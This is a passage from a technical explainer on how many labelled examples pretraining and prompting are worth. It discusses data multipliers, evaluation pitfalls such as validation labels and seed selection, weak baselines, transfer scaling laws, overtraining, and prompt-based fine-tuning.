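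Some of this advantage may come from RoBERTa's size and design, since the LSTM is a different and much smaller network. Wang and colleagues also used test-set accuracy to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates both models' scores slightly. Their abstract reports a final gap within 1%, but their results support this only on the Amazon datasets, and only for LSTMs that used RoBERTa's pretrained word embeddings. On those datasets, LSTMs trained entirely from scratch finished about 1.3 points behind RoBERTa. They were also at least 20 times faster, so a company with millions of labels might still prefer one.

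### Labels outside the training set

Howard and Ruder's figure of 100 labels counts only the training set. They also held back 10% of the original training data for validation, which for IMDb is 2,500 labelled reviews. They tuned ULMFiT's main settings on IMDb validation data, and the error rates in the low-label experiment are validation errors.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argues that results like this overestimate how well a method works when labels are scarce. It distinguishes tuned few-shot learning, where researchers choose settings using a large validation set, from true few-shot learning, where they have only the few training examples. Anyone with a large labelled validation set could train on it instead, so the paper recommends counting every labelled example that influenced any choice about the method.

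To measure the effect, they gave 32 labelled examples per task to ADAPET, which was then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE tests of language understanding. They tried 16 combinations of when training stopped and what share of the words the model had to predict. The table gives the average score over eight tasks.

| How the combination was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best on the large validation set | 77.2 |
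| At random | 73.9 |
| By code length on the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| By cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Worst on the large validation set | 69.4 |

Cross-validation trains on part of the 32 examples, tests on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. Neither cross-validation nor code length did better than choosing settings at random. Without the extra labels, ADAPET also scored lower than two earlier methods it had seemed to outperform. A preliminary analysis suggested that picking better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples.

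The researchers found the same problem with the wording of prompts. For each of nine language models, they used five examples to choose among about a dozen prompts for each type of factual question. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and using 40 examples instead of five didn't clearly help.

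Counting the 2,500 validation labels on both sides of the IMDb comparison reduces the multiplier of 100 to 4.8 (12,500 labels from scratch against 2,600 for ULMFiT) and the multiplier of 10 to 1.3. This overcorrects, because Howard and Ruder needed many of those labels only to measure the error precisely. ULMFiT also trained for a fixed 50 epochs in the low-label experiment, while the from-scratch classifier used the validation set to decide when to stop. The objection applies less to the AG News results, because most of ULMFiT's settings there came from IMDb.

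A method that doesn't depend much on its settings can do without validation labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) responds to Perez and colleagues with a study of PET, which fine-tunes a model using several prompts and combines the results. PET did better than even the best single prompt, so there was no need to identify that prompt. It also worked well with uninformative prompts and different training settings. Without any tuning on a development set, it came close to human performance on seven of the 11 real-world tasks in a benchmark.

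### Choosing the best seed

Researchers can also inflate a score by training with many random seeds and reporting the best run. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE 625 times, and their best run scored 77.3% on the validation set. Earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model and training recipe. On CoLA, the best run scored 67.6, compared with 60.6 and 62.1 in those papers. The expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs they tried.

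Some of that gain is luck, because the run that scores best on 277 validation examples won't have as large a lead on new ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated the procedure by repeatedly drawing samples from 50 fine-tuned models, choosing the model in each sample with the highest validation score, and checking it on separate test data. Drawing more models always raised the expected validation score but eventually lowered the expected test score, so they recommend only five or ten runs.

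A lucky seed can also inflate a data multiplier. In the two-curve example, a seed that lowered the pretrained model's measured error with 1,000 labels from 14.2% to 12.2% would raise the multiplier from 2.8 to 4.4.

### Pretraining text and computing time

The multiplier also excludes unlabelled text. Ten thousand IMDb reviews contain about 2.4 million words. ULMFiT matched a classifier trained on those reviews with a hundredth of the labels, but it also used 103 million words of Wikipedia and nearly 12 million words of unlabelled reviews, almost 50 times as much text. Radford and colleagues' figure of a dozen labels likewise excludes a month of pretraining on Amazon reviews using four graphics processors.

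Whether to count the pretraining text depends on the question. Howard and Ruder point out that general pretraining has to happen only once, and a website can download the finished model for almost nothing. Labelling is then most of the editor's work, and the label count measures it well. But the figure of 100 leaves out the pretraining text, which has to be counted if the question is how much language a network must be trained on before it can classify a film review.

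### A weak baseline

A data multiplier can also be large because the reference method is poor. Dai and Le report IMDb results for several classifiers, including a simple one without a neural network. It assigns a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words based on how much more often they occur in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones, then adds up the weights.

| Classifier | IMDb test error |
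|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch, tuned | 13.50% |
| LSTM with pretrained word embeddings only | 10.00% |
| Words and word pairs, no neural network | 8.78% |
| Whole LSTM pretrained as an autoencoder | 7.24% |

Pretraining the whole network lowered the LSTM's error by 6.3 points compared with training it from scratch. Three quarters of that reduction was needed just to match the word-pair classifier.

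Other LSTMs trained from scratch did better than Dai and Le's but still fell short of the word-pair classifier. *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016) reports an error of 10.9% with 20,000 labels, and Howard and Ruder's classifier reached 9.93% with slightly more. If the word-pair classifier also beats Howard and Ruder's with 10,000 labels, it needs fewer than 10,000 to match ULMFiT with 100, which is less than 100 times as many.

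Usherwood and Smit (2019), in *Low-Shot Classification*, object to Howard and Ruder's comparison with models trained from scratch. They argue that deep networks trained this way usually need thousands of examples per class, so nobody with 100 labels should consider one, and that the right comparison is with the strongest older methods. They tested BERT-base against naive Bayes and support vector machines, two older kinds of classifier, on labelling Amazon reviews and Twitter posts as negative, neutral or positive. BERT was ahead by 9.7% on average with 100 labels per class and by 1.8% with 1,000.

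This suggests that pretraining still helps on small datasets compared with a sensible baseline, but that the advantage shrinks quickly. BERT also lost less accuracy (at most 3.2%) than the older methods (up to 20.6%) when trained on one kind of text and tested on the other. But the researchers chose the settings for all the methods using validation sets with 1,000 to 5,000 labels per class, many more than the classifiers were trained on.

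### Dutch book reviews

*The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (2019) provides the best support for ULMFiT against a simple baseline. Van der Burgh and Verberne collected 110,000 Dutch book reviews and trained classifiers on 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 labelled reviews, drawing ten random samples of each size. They compared ULMFiT with a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight, chosen to make the margin between the two classes as wide as possible.

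They first pretrained a language model on 92 million tokens of Dutch Wikipedia, then continued pretraining it on 105,000 of the reviews, without labels. They then froze the language model and trained only the layers on top, to avoid overfitting and forgetting. The support vector machine used the same 105,000 reviews, but only to learn how common each word is.

ULMFiT was more accurate at every size. The researchers had expected the support vector machine, the simpler method, to do better with the least data. With 1,600 labels, ULMFiT was at least 89.54% accurate in all ten samples, while the support vector machine was 89.16% accurate with all 15,000. The multiplier at 1,600 labels is therefore at least 9, this time compared with a method that people actually use on small datasets.

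The corresponding multiplier in Howard and Ruder's experiment is 100 because ULMFiT had so much unlabelled text from the task, though they measured it at 100 labels. Results for both methods varied a lot between samples at the smallest sizes, so a single sample of 100 reviews would be a poor basis for any multiplier.

### What training from scratch is good for

Training the same transformer from scratch is still the right comparison for finding out what pretraining contributes, because only the starting weights differ. When a pretrained transformer beats a word-pair classifier, the reason may be its pretraining or its ability to take account of word order.

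*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) includes a comparison of this kind, using just 20 labelled IMDb reviews.

| Starting weights of the transformer | IMDb error with 20 labels |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.27% |
| BERT-base | 18.40% |
| BERT-large | 11.72% |
| BERT-large after further training on the task's text | 6.50% |

With random weights, the transformer did little better than guessing, and pretrained weights removed more than half of its errors. The BERT-large result also makes it more likely that a failed run explains why Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah got only 50% accuracy from the same model with 200 labels.

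The paper's own method gives an even larger ratio. Besides the 20 labelled reviews, it trains on unlabelled ones, which it translates into French and back to get paraphrases. The model is trained to give the same prediction for a review and its paraphrase. Its error was 4.20%, compared with 4.51% for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-large on all 25,000 labels, 1,250 times as many. Both classifiers started from BERT-large, so the ratio measures the benefit of the unlabelled reviews and the paraphrasing, not the benefit of pretraining over starting from random weights. On Yelp's five-star ratings, a harder task, the same method had an error of 32.08% with 2,500 labels, well above the 29.32% that BERT-large reached with 650,000.

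A comparison with training from scratch is only fair if the from-scratch network is well trained. Howard and Ruder trained theirs with early stopping but otherwise used the settings they had tuned for ULMFiT. Tuning the settings for that network might have lowered its error and reduced the multiplier.

The editor only needs to know which method gives the best classifier for the time available, not why it works, so the editor's comparison should include every alternative that is quick to try.

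### Simple classifiers against newer models

Simple classifiers remain competitive on some tasks. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that logistic regression on word counts beat several BERT-family models in an earlier study, though such classifiers tend to do worse when labels are few or some classes are rare.

*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, November 2026) reports a comparison that avoids several of the problems above. The task was to sort one person's emails, in Italian and English, by type. Lucca fine-tuned two models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, that were already specialised in choosing among listed options. The baseline was logistic regression on words, word pairs and short strings of characters. Lucca registered the predictions before any fine-tuning, never used the 135 test emails to choose anything, and counted validation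 emails towards each label budget, so a budget of 100 labels covered both training and validation. The table gives accuracy averaged over two seeds.

| Labelled emails | Logistic regression | 0.8-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1% | 49.3% | Not run |
| 100 | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| 400 | 75.2% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| 587 | 73.3% | 74.1% | 76.7% |

With 50 labels, the smaller model did worse than always guessing the most common type, which would be 58.5% accurate. Training lasted at most three epochs, or a few dozen steps at this size, so it may have stopped too soon. With 100 or more labels, the test set is too small to distinguish the methods. Each email accounts for 0.74 percentage points of accuracy, and the 95% interval for logistic regression with all the labels runs from 65% to 80%.

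On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needs a reply, logistic regression had the higher average at every size. The 4-billion-parameter model was better at recognising rare types of email, which logistic regression never predicted. Lucca recommends keeping logistic regression for this inbox, partly because it answers in under a millisecond, while the fine-tuned models take 0.3 to 1.7 seconds.

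Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, used larger test sets. They compared naive Bayes with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on up to about 11,000 labelled examples. DistilBERT overtook naive Bayes only at about 250 labels on Amazon reviews and AG News, and it never did on 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to assign messages to one of 20 discussion groups. With 100 labels, naive Bayes was ahead on all three datasets. Too few training steps may again be part of the reason, because 100 examples in batches of 32 make only four steps per epoch.

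A larger pretrained model did better. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on the full sets of 10,000 or more labels, and of a model with 27 billion weights that used no labels.

| Model | Labels | Amazon reviews | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10,000 or more | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 10,000 or more | 93.5% | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 or more | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% |
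| Qwen3.6-27B, prompt only | 0 | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% |

On the two topic tasks, naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labels to match a model that had seen none, and with that many labels it was still almost ten points behind on Amazon reviews. A data multiplier can't describe this, because it would mean dividing by zero. Labels still helped on the topic tasks, where the smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on them, scored more than four points higher than the larger one did with prompting. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* that small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match large prompted ones, and considerably more on two-class tasks. Sada and colleagues' Amazon results fit the finding about two-class tasks, because even 10,000 labels didn't put a fine-tuned model ahead there.

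However, the Amazon reviews have been public for years, so the large model may have seen them during pretraining, perhaps with their ratings. Sada and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a sentiment task that was less likely to be in the pretraining text. On that task, naive Bayes trained on labels was 81.7% accurate and the prompted model was 73.0% accurate.

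## Effective data transferred: pretraining measured in fine-tuning data

A data multiplier like ULMFiT's describes one point on a learning curve, so the film website can't use it to predict results for a different model or number of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) looked for a formula that could make such predictions. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict the next token in Python programs. Some models started from random weights. Others had first trained on ordinary text from the web, Wikipedia and books, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages.

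The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on Python, measured its loss on new Python code, and worked out how much Python a same-sized model would need to reach that loss from scratch. The effective data transferred is that amount minus the Python used for fine-tuning. If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters does as well as one trained from scratch on 50 million, the effective data transferred is 49 million characters, and the data multiplier, the ratio of the two amounts, is 50.

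This is a horizontal reading of the learning curves for two networks that differ only in their starting weights.

### The formula and a worked example

With scarce fine-tuning data, the results closely followed

D_T = k × D_F^a × N^b

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, also in characters.
- N is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
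- k, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

| Pretraining | k | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent *b* was the same for both kinds of pretraining, so Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the model's design and the target data. They treat *a* as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target data, with a smaller value meaning closer.

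Take a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python:

300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7

40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million characters

That is about 475 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's measured curves give a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case. The formula is a compromise across models that differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000, so it won't match every measurement, but a twofold discrepancy is a reason not to quote such multipliers precisely.

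Web text contains some Python, so part of the benefit of pretraining might come from training on Python directly. Before any fine-tuning, the larger pretrained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If the text had already contained the same amount and nothing else had helped, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. Each added character had the effect of about 3.5 characters of Python used alone, so most of the benefit must have come from the surrounding text. The test doesn't show how much pretraining on text without any Python would help.

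### Why the multiplier falls as data grows

Dividing the formula by the amount of fine-tuning data gives the multiplier:

multiplier = (D_F + D_T) / D_F ≈ k × N^b / D_F^(1−a)

The approximation works when D_T is much larger than D_F. Because *a* is less than 1, the ratio of D_T to D_F falls as D_F grows. With text pretraining, ten times as much fine-tuning data raises the effective data transferred only 1.5-fold, so the ratio falls by a factor of 6.6. The table shows this ratio for the model with 40 million weights, assuming that the formula holds at all three sizes.

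| Fine-tuning data (characters) | D_T, text | D_T / D_F, text | D_T, text and code | D_T / D_F, text and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 680 million | 230 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 849 million | 28 |

If *a* were 0, pretraining would be worth the same number of characters of Python however much Python the model was then fine-tuned on, whereas an *a* of 1 would mean that pretraining multiplied the fine-tuning data by a constant factor. Both fitted values are close to 0, so pretraining on text acts more like adding a fixed amount of Python than like multiplying the fine-tuning data.

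The exponents also show how increases in model size compare with increases in fine-tuning data. For a model pretrained on text, ten times as many weights raise D_T by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4. A hundred times as much fine-tuning data has about the same effect, raising it by a factor of 100^0.18, or 2.3. With the mixed pretraining, where *a* is smaller, matching a tenfold increase in weights would take about 9,000 times as much fine-tuning data.

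With a small, fixed amount of Python to train on, pretrained models kept improving as they grew, while models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size.

### From Python to labelled reviews

Hernandez and colleagues restrict the formula to a low-data range that depends on model size. For each size, they estimated how much Python a model needs to come within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. A dataset is in the low-data range if it is at most a tenth of that amount. Above this range, the learning curves are too flat to read horizontal distances reliably, and the formula no longer fits well.

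The training settings came from earlier work on training from scratch with plenty of text. Each batch held about 524,000 tokens, over five times as many as the smallest fine-tuning set, and the learning rate took 3,000 steps to warm up. Training on small datasets ended before the warm-up finished. Better settings might have helped these small runs more than the larger from-scratch runs they were compared with, which would raise the multiplier. However, a few trials with other learning rates brought no improvement.

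The formula also fails when there is no fine-tuning data, because it gives no transfer even though a pretrained model can already predict some Python. The researchers avoid this by entering a single character of fine-tuning data, which gives the equivalent of 370 million characters for a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion weights). They call this estimate speculative because it extends the formula to models about a hundred times larger than any they tested.

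The experiments tested only transfer to Python, and only on predicting unlabelled text. The editor's 200 reviews contain about 300,000 characters, as in the worked example. A model learning to predict that text has roughly 60,000 tokens to practise on, but the website's classifier has only 200 labels. Putting 200 into the formula as the amount of fine-tuning data gives a D_T of 38 million, which cannot be a number of labelled reviews.

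For a similar law to hold for a few hundred labels, several things would have to be true:

- A same-sized network trained from scratch would have to match the pretrained one eventually, given enough labels. Otherwise the effective data is undefined.
- Training would have to work at every dataset size. A failed run would look like a huge shortage of data.
- Results for different numbers of labels and sizes of model would have to follow a power law, with new values of *k*, *a* and *b* measured in labels.
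- That law would have to continue down to a few hundred examples, where the choice of examples alone can move the result by several points.

Hernandez and colleagues list transfer to labelled tasks as an open question. They suggest that anyone deciding whether to collect more data could first fine-tune a model on 1% and 10% of what they have, to see how quickly it improves. For the editor, that would mean training on two reviews and then on 20.

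### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining made small models worse when Python was plentiful. Models with about a million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters to train on. The small pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python that should have brought them within 1% of their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining hardens the weights so that they adapt less well to new data. The effective data transferred is then negative, but their formula always gives a positive number.

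They didn't try to fix the problem with different training settings, and they note that large models might behave differently. Ossification is also unlikely to affect the film website, because it appeared only when the target data was so plentiful that pretraining was hardly needed.

Later work found that pretraining can do harm even when target data isn't plentiful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.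 They didn't find it in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The saved copies also differed in their learning rate, which falls during pretraining, so Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models and lowered the rate to zero in every run. These models had 15 to 90 million weights and were trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. When the same amount of random noise was added to the weights of each model, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Beyond some point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

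Some of their tests fine-tuned a model with 30 million weights on small classification datasets. Even with the best learning rate for each amount of pretraining, very long pretraining eventually raised the loss on new examples from RTE (an entailment task) and TREC (a question-type task). With film-review sentences, it worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of web text but not its performance on the reviews. However, 128 billion tokens is over 4,000 per weight, while researchers recommend roughly 20 for the most efficient use of computing power.

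The cause seems to differ from ossification. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that overtrained models learn new features more readily and forget old ones more easily, whereas an ossified model has trouble learning new ones. They attribute this to sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Near a minimum, along the steepest direction,

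rise in loss ≈ ½ × sharpness × (change in weights)²

If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in that direction, the pretraining loss rises by 0.05 when the sharpness is 10 and by 0.5 when it is 100. According to Rofin and colleagues, lowering the learning rate during pretraining lets the model reach sharper regions of the loss surface. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each. Among runs that had reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability.

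A lower learning rate can therefore reduce the damage, but Springer and colleagues warn that it can also stop the model from learning the new task well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead proposes changing the pretraining to steer the weights away from sharp places. It tests this method on models with 60 million weights, trained on up to 192 billion tokens.

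How abruptly training switches from pretraining to fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports fine-tuning copies of OLMo-1B with different amounts of pretraining, while gradually replacing the pretraining loss with the instruction-tuning loss. This reduced the damage from overtraining, and on one of the two instruction datasets the copy with the most pretraining performed best. The damage therefore comes at least partly from how people fine-tune these models.

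*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-style models become worse at learning new data after very long training, even when the mix of training text never changes. The paper fits a law for when this decline begins. It starts later in larger models, but the delay grows more slowly than model size.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues' formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, adds one, using a formula from earlier work on images:

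loss = (A / p^c + G) / f^d + E

Here *p* is the number of pretraining steps, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data in tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. As pretraining continues, A / p^c shrinks towards zero, leaving only *G* in the brackets. Barnett calls *G* the transfer gap, which represents what the model has to learn from the target data however long it pretrains.

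Barnett took 15 saved copies of Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. He fine-tuned each on five kinds of data, in ten amounts from 10 to 1,100 tokens, for a total of 750 runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Exponent d | Remaining loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies from a fantasy world | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
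| Company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |

The invented biographies have the largest gap, as expected, since their facts appear nowhere in the pretraining text. By the end of Pythia's 143,000 steps, their A / p^c has fallen to about 0.05. Unlimited further pretraining would remove only about 2% of the loss above *E*, while ten times as much fine-tuning data would remove about 25%. For the mathematics papers, the same two changes would remove about 20% and 13%, so more pretraining would help more, although the 95% interval for their gap runs from 0 to 0.17.

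A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two kinds of data are similar. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the company emails, although the emails were in the pretraining text and a genome isn't language. But the genome's remaining loss is much higher, and Barnett suggests that it contains little that a model can learn. Random digits would have a small gap for the same reason.

Barnett's formula also disagrees with Hernandez and colleagues' about the multiplier. To find how much fine-tuning data a model without pretraining would need, one sets its loss equal to that of the pretrained model. The formula is slightly shifted so that it works at zero steps, where the brackets contain A + G. Solving the equation gives

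multiplier = ((A + G) / (A / p^c + G))^(1/d)

This formula doesn't include the amount of fine-tuning data, so the multiplier is the same for 10 tokens as for 1,000. (Barnett gives a more complicated expression, but it doesn't follow from the equation before it.) In the Python experiments, the multiplier fell steadily as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. The two studies cover different amounts of data, so each formula might hold in the range its study covered.

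The size of Barnett's multiplier is a bigger problem. For the invented biographies it is about 4 × 10¹⁶, which is absurd. The exponent *d* is so small that the calculation raises the ratio of the two brackets, about 110, to the eighth power. The calculation also relies on the loss of a model with no pretraining, which Barnett never measured, since the earliest copy had already trained on about 500 million tokens. The formula is safer for calculating the loss directly, which is how Barnett prefers to use it, than for calculating equivalent amounts of data.

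*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) gives some mathematical support for laws of this general kind by deriving them for ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and penalises large weights. When the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets together allow faster learning than either does alone, pretraining followed by fine-tuning learns at the best possible rate if it is well tuned. The best penalty during pretraining doesn't depend on the target task, so one pretrained model can serve many tasks. The paper also reports signs of similar behaviour in language models.

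### Multipliers from an inverted curve

Researchers now use the same idea to compare training methods with each other. Kim and colleagues first trained models by a standard method on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each size:

loss = A / D^α + E

where *D* is the number of training tokens. Turning the formula round gives the amount of data that the standard method needs to reach any given loss:

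D = (A / (loss − E))^(1/α)

To assess a new method, they put its loss into this second formula and divide the result by the amount of data the method actually used. At 200 million tokens, the standard method's loss was 3.75. The best method combined heavy weight decay with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, and its estimated loss was 3.17. The fitted curves have values of *E* between 1.89 and 1.96 and exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. Taking the middle of each range gives

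multiplier ≈ ((3.75 − 1.93) / (3.17 − 1.93))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

Kim and colleagues report a multiplier of 5.17. A 15% reduction in loss amounts to a fivefold saving in data because the standard method improves so slowly with more text. For the same reason, a small error in the loss produces a larger error in the multiplier. If the loss of 3.17 were off by 0.02, the multiplier could be as low as about 4.8 or as high as about 5.5.

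That loss is also extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, had a multiplier of 3.75, and a single model of that size with tuned weight decay had 2.09.

If two curves have the same *E* and the same exponent α, the multiplier is (A of the standard method / A of the new one)^(1/α) at every dataset size. The fitted values are close enough that Kim and colleagues predict the saving will persist with more data. The prediction is tentative because each curve has three constants fitted to only four points.

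They also report a multiplier of 17.5 from a more direct comparison, in which they trained Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The ratio isn't a proper multiplier, because the single model might have scored as well with fewer tokens. The ensemble also takes eight times as much computation to run as the single model.

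Kotha and Liang measured their replay results against a reference method that mixes the target data evenly into pretraining. They trained the reference on 4 to 64 million tokens of target data and used the resulting loss curve to convert each fine-tuning method's loss into the amount of target data the reference would need to reach it. They then compared two methods by dividing one amount by the other. Because the reference isn't one of the methods being compared, their claim about how many times more data one method would need to match another holds only if the weaker method improves with data at the same rate as the reference.

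The order and timing of training can change these multipliers more than replay did. When Kotha and Liang put pretraining and fine-tuning under a single learning-rate schedule, the results matched ordinary fine-tuning on 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target data. On mathematical text, lowering the learning rate only in the last 10% of training, instead of throughout, gave a multiplier of 28. That estimate must lie outside the range of the fitted curve, because the largest reference dataset was only 16 times the smallest, although they say that all their estimates stay within it.

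Expressing training data as an equivalent amount of other data can also hide the harm it does to a model. Lovelace and colleagues criticise a 2023 formula that converts repeated passes over a dataset into an equivalent amount of fresh text. In that formula, each further pass adds less fresh text, but never a negative amount, so the formula can't predict that another pass will make the model worse. They instead count repeated text as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of weights per token of unique text.

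For 250 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, the older formula gave an optimum of 500 million weights and seven passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave 700 million weights and five passes, and that model predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 22.9 instead of 23.9.

### Model size against labelled pairs

Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, come closer to the website's problem because they fine-tune on labelled examples. Their models learn to match search queries with relevant passages. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on 5,000 to 320,000 labelled pairs, continued each run until the loss on held-out data began to rise, and recorded the lowest point. The 35 results closely follow

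lowest loss = 100.28 / (N^0.161 × U^0.206)

where *N* is again the number of weights without those for vocabulary and positions, and *U* is the number of different labelled pairs. When Fu and Zhan left out all the results for one model size and predicted them from the rest, the average error was 3.3%.

Ten times as many labelled pairs reduce the loss by 38%, and ten times as many weights reduce it by 31%. A tenfold increase in model size therefore reduces the loss about as much as six times as many labelled pairs, far less than the factor of 100 in the Python experiments. The tasks and the measures differ, so neither figure applies generally. Fu and Zhan didn't train any models from scratch, so their law doesn't show how much of the performance comes from pretraining.

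Fu and Zhan also compare how much computing a larger model and more data require. Larger models needed fewer steps to reach their lowest loss, while more data required almost proportionally more steps, so the computing needed for fine-tuning grows as N^0.494 × U^0.923. Dividing each exponent in the loss formula by the matching exponent here gives 0.326 for model size and 0.223 for data. They therefore describe a larger model as 1.46 times as efficient a use of computing as more data. Doubling the computing used reduces the loss by about 20% if it goes into a larger model and by about 14% if it goes into more data.

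This ratio leaves out the costs of pretraining the larger model and of labelling. Including the labelling cost would strengthen the case for a larger model at the film website, where the editor's time is the main expense. But the smallest training set in the study is 25 times the size of the editor's. The fitted law also has no minimum loss, which can't be right if some of the labels are wrong.

Two of their runs show this trade. A BERT model with 26 million weights reached a loss of 0.720 after fine-tuning on about 40,000 pairs. A model with 86 million weights reached 0.690 with about half as many pairs and 8% more compute.

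## What a prompt is worth in labelled examples

Most of the fine-tuned classifiers described so far have a new head that starts with random weights. The film website can do without a new head by having the model predict a word as the label. It adds "Overall, the film was" and a blank to the end of each review, and counts "good" as favourable and "bad" as unfavourable. A pretrained model can then classify reviews before any fine-tuning, though perhaps badly. The value of this prompt can also be expressed as a number of labelled reviews.

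### Classification as filling in a word

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) gives an example from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. The example's passage describes posthumous marriage and mentions that it is legal in France. The question is "can u marry a dead person in france?"

A classifier head gives the model two outputs that don't initially mean yes or no, so the model has to learn what each one means from labelled examples.

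A prompt replaces the head with two things. The pattern is the added wording, here "Based on the previous passage" before the question and a blank after it. The verbalizer is the list that links words to labels, here "Yes" to true and "No" to false. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06, "No" 0.02, and all other words the remaining 0.92. Ignoring the other words, the probability of true is

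0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75

and the loss is −ln(0.75), or 0.29. Gradient descent can then lower this loss in the usual way, changing all the pretrained weights. This is prompt-based fine-tuning.

### The area between two learning curves

Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and seven other tasks, both with a head and with a prompt. For each task they started with 10 training examples and increased the number in steps up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size, for a total of 1,892 runs. To avoid failed runs, they used a low learning rate and at least 250 training steps. They then compared the two learning curves for each task:

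1. Find the band of scores that both curves reach.
2. At each score in the band, measure how many more examples the head needs than the prompt.
3. Add up these distances over the whole band, which gives the area between the curves.
4. Divide the area by the height of the band.

The result is the average data advantage, a number of examples. Suppose the website's two curves look like this:

| Accuracy | Labels needed with a prompt | Labels needed with a head | Difference |
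|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 70% | 50 | 250 | 200 |
| 80% | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| 90% | 800 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Between 60% and 70% accuracy, the difference averages 150 labels, which gives an area of 150 × 10 = 1,500. The next two areas are 3,000 and 7,000, for a total of 11,500. Dividing this by the band's height of 30 points gives an average advantage of about 383 labels.

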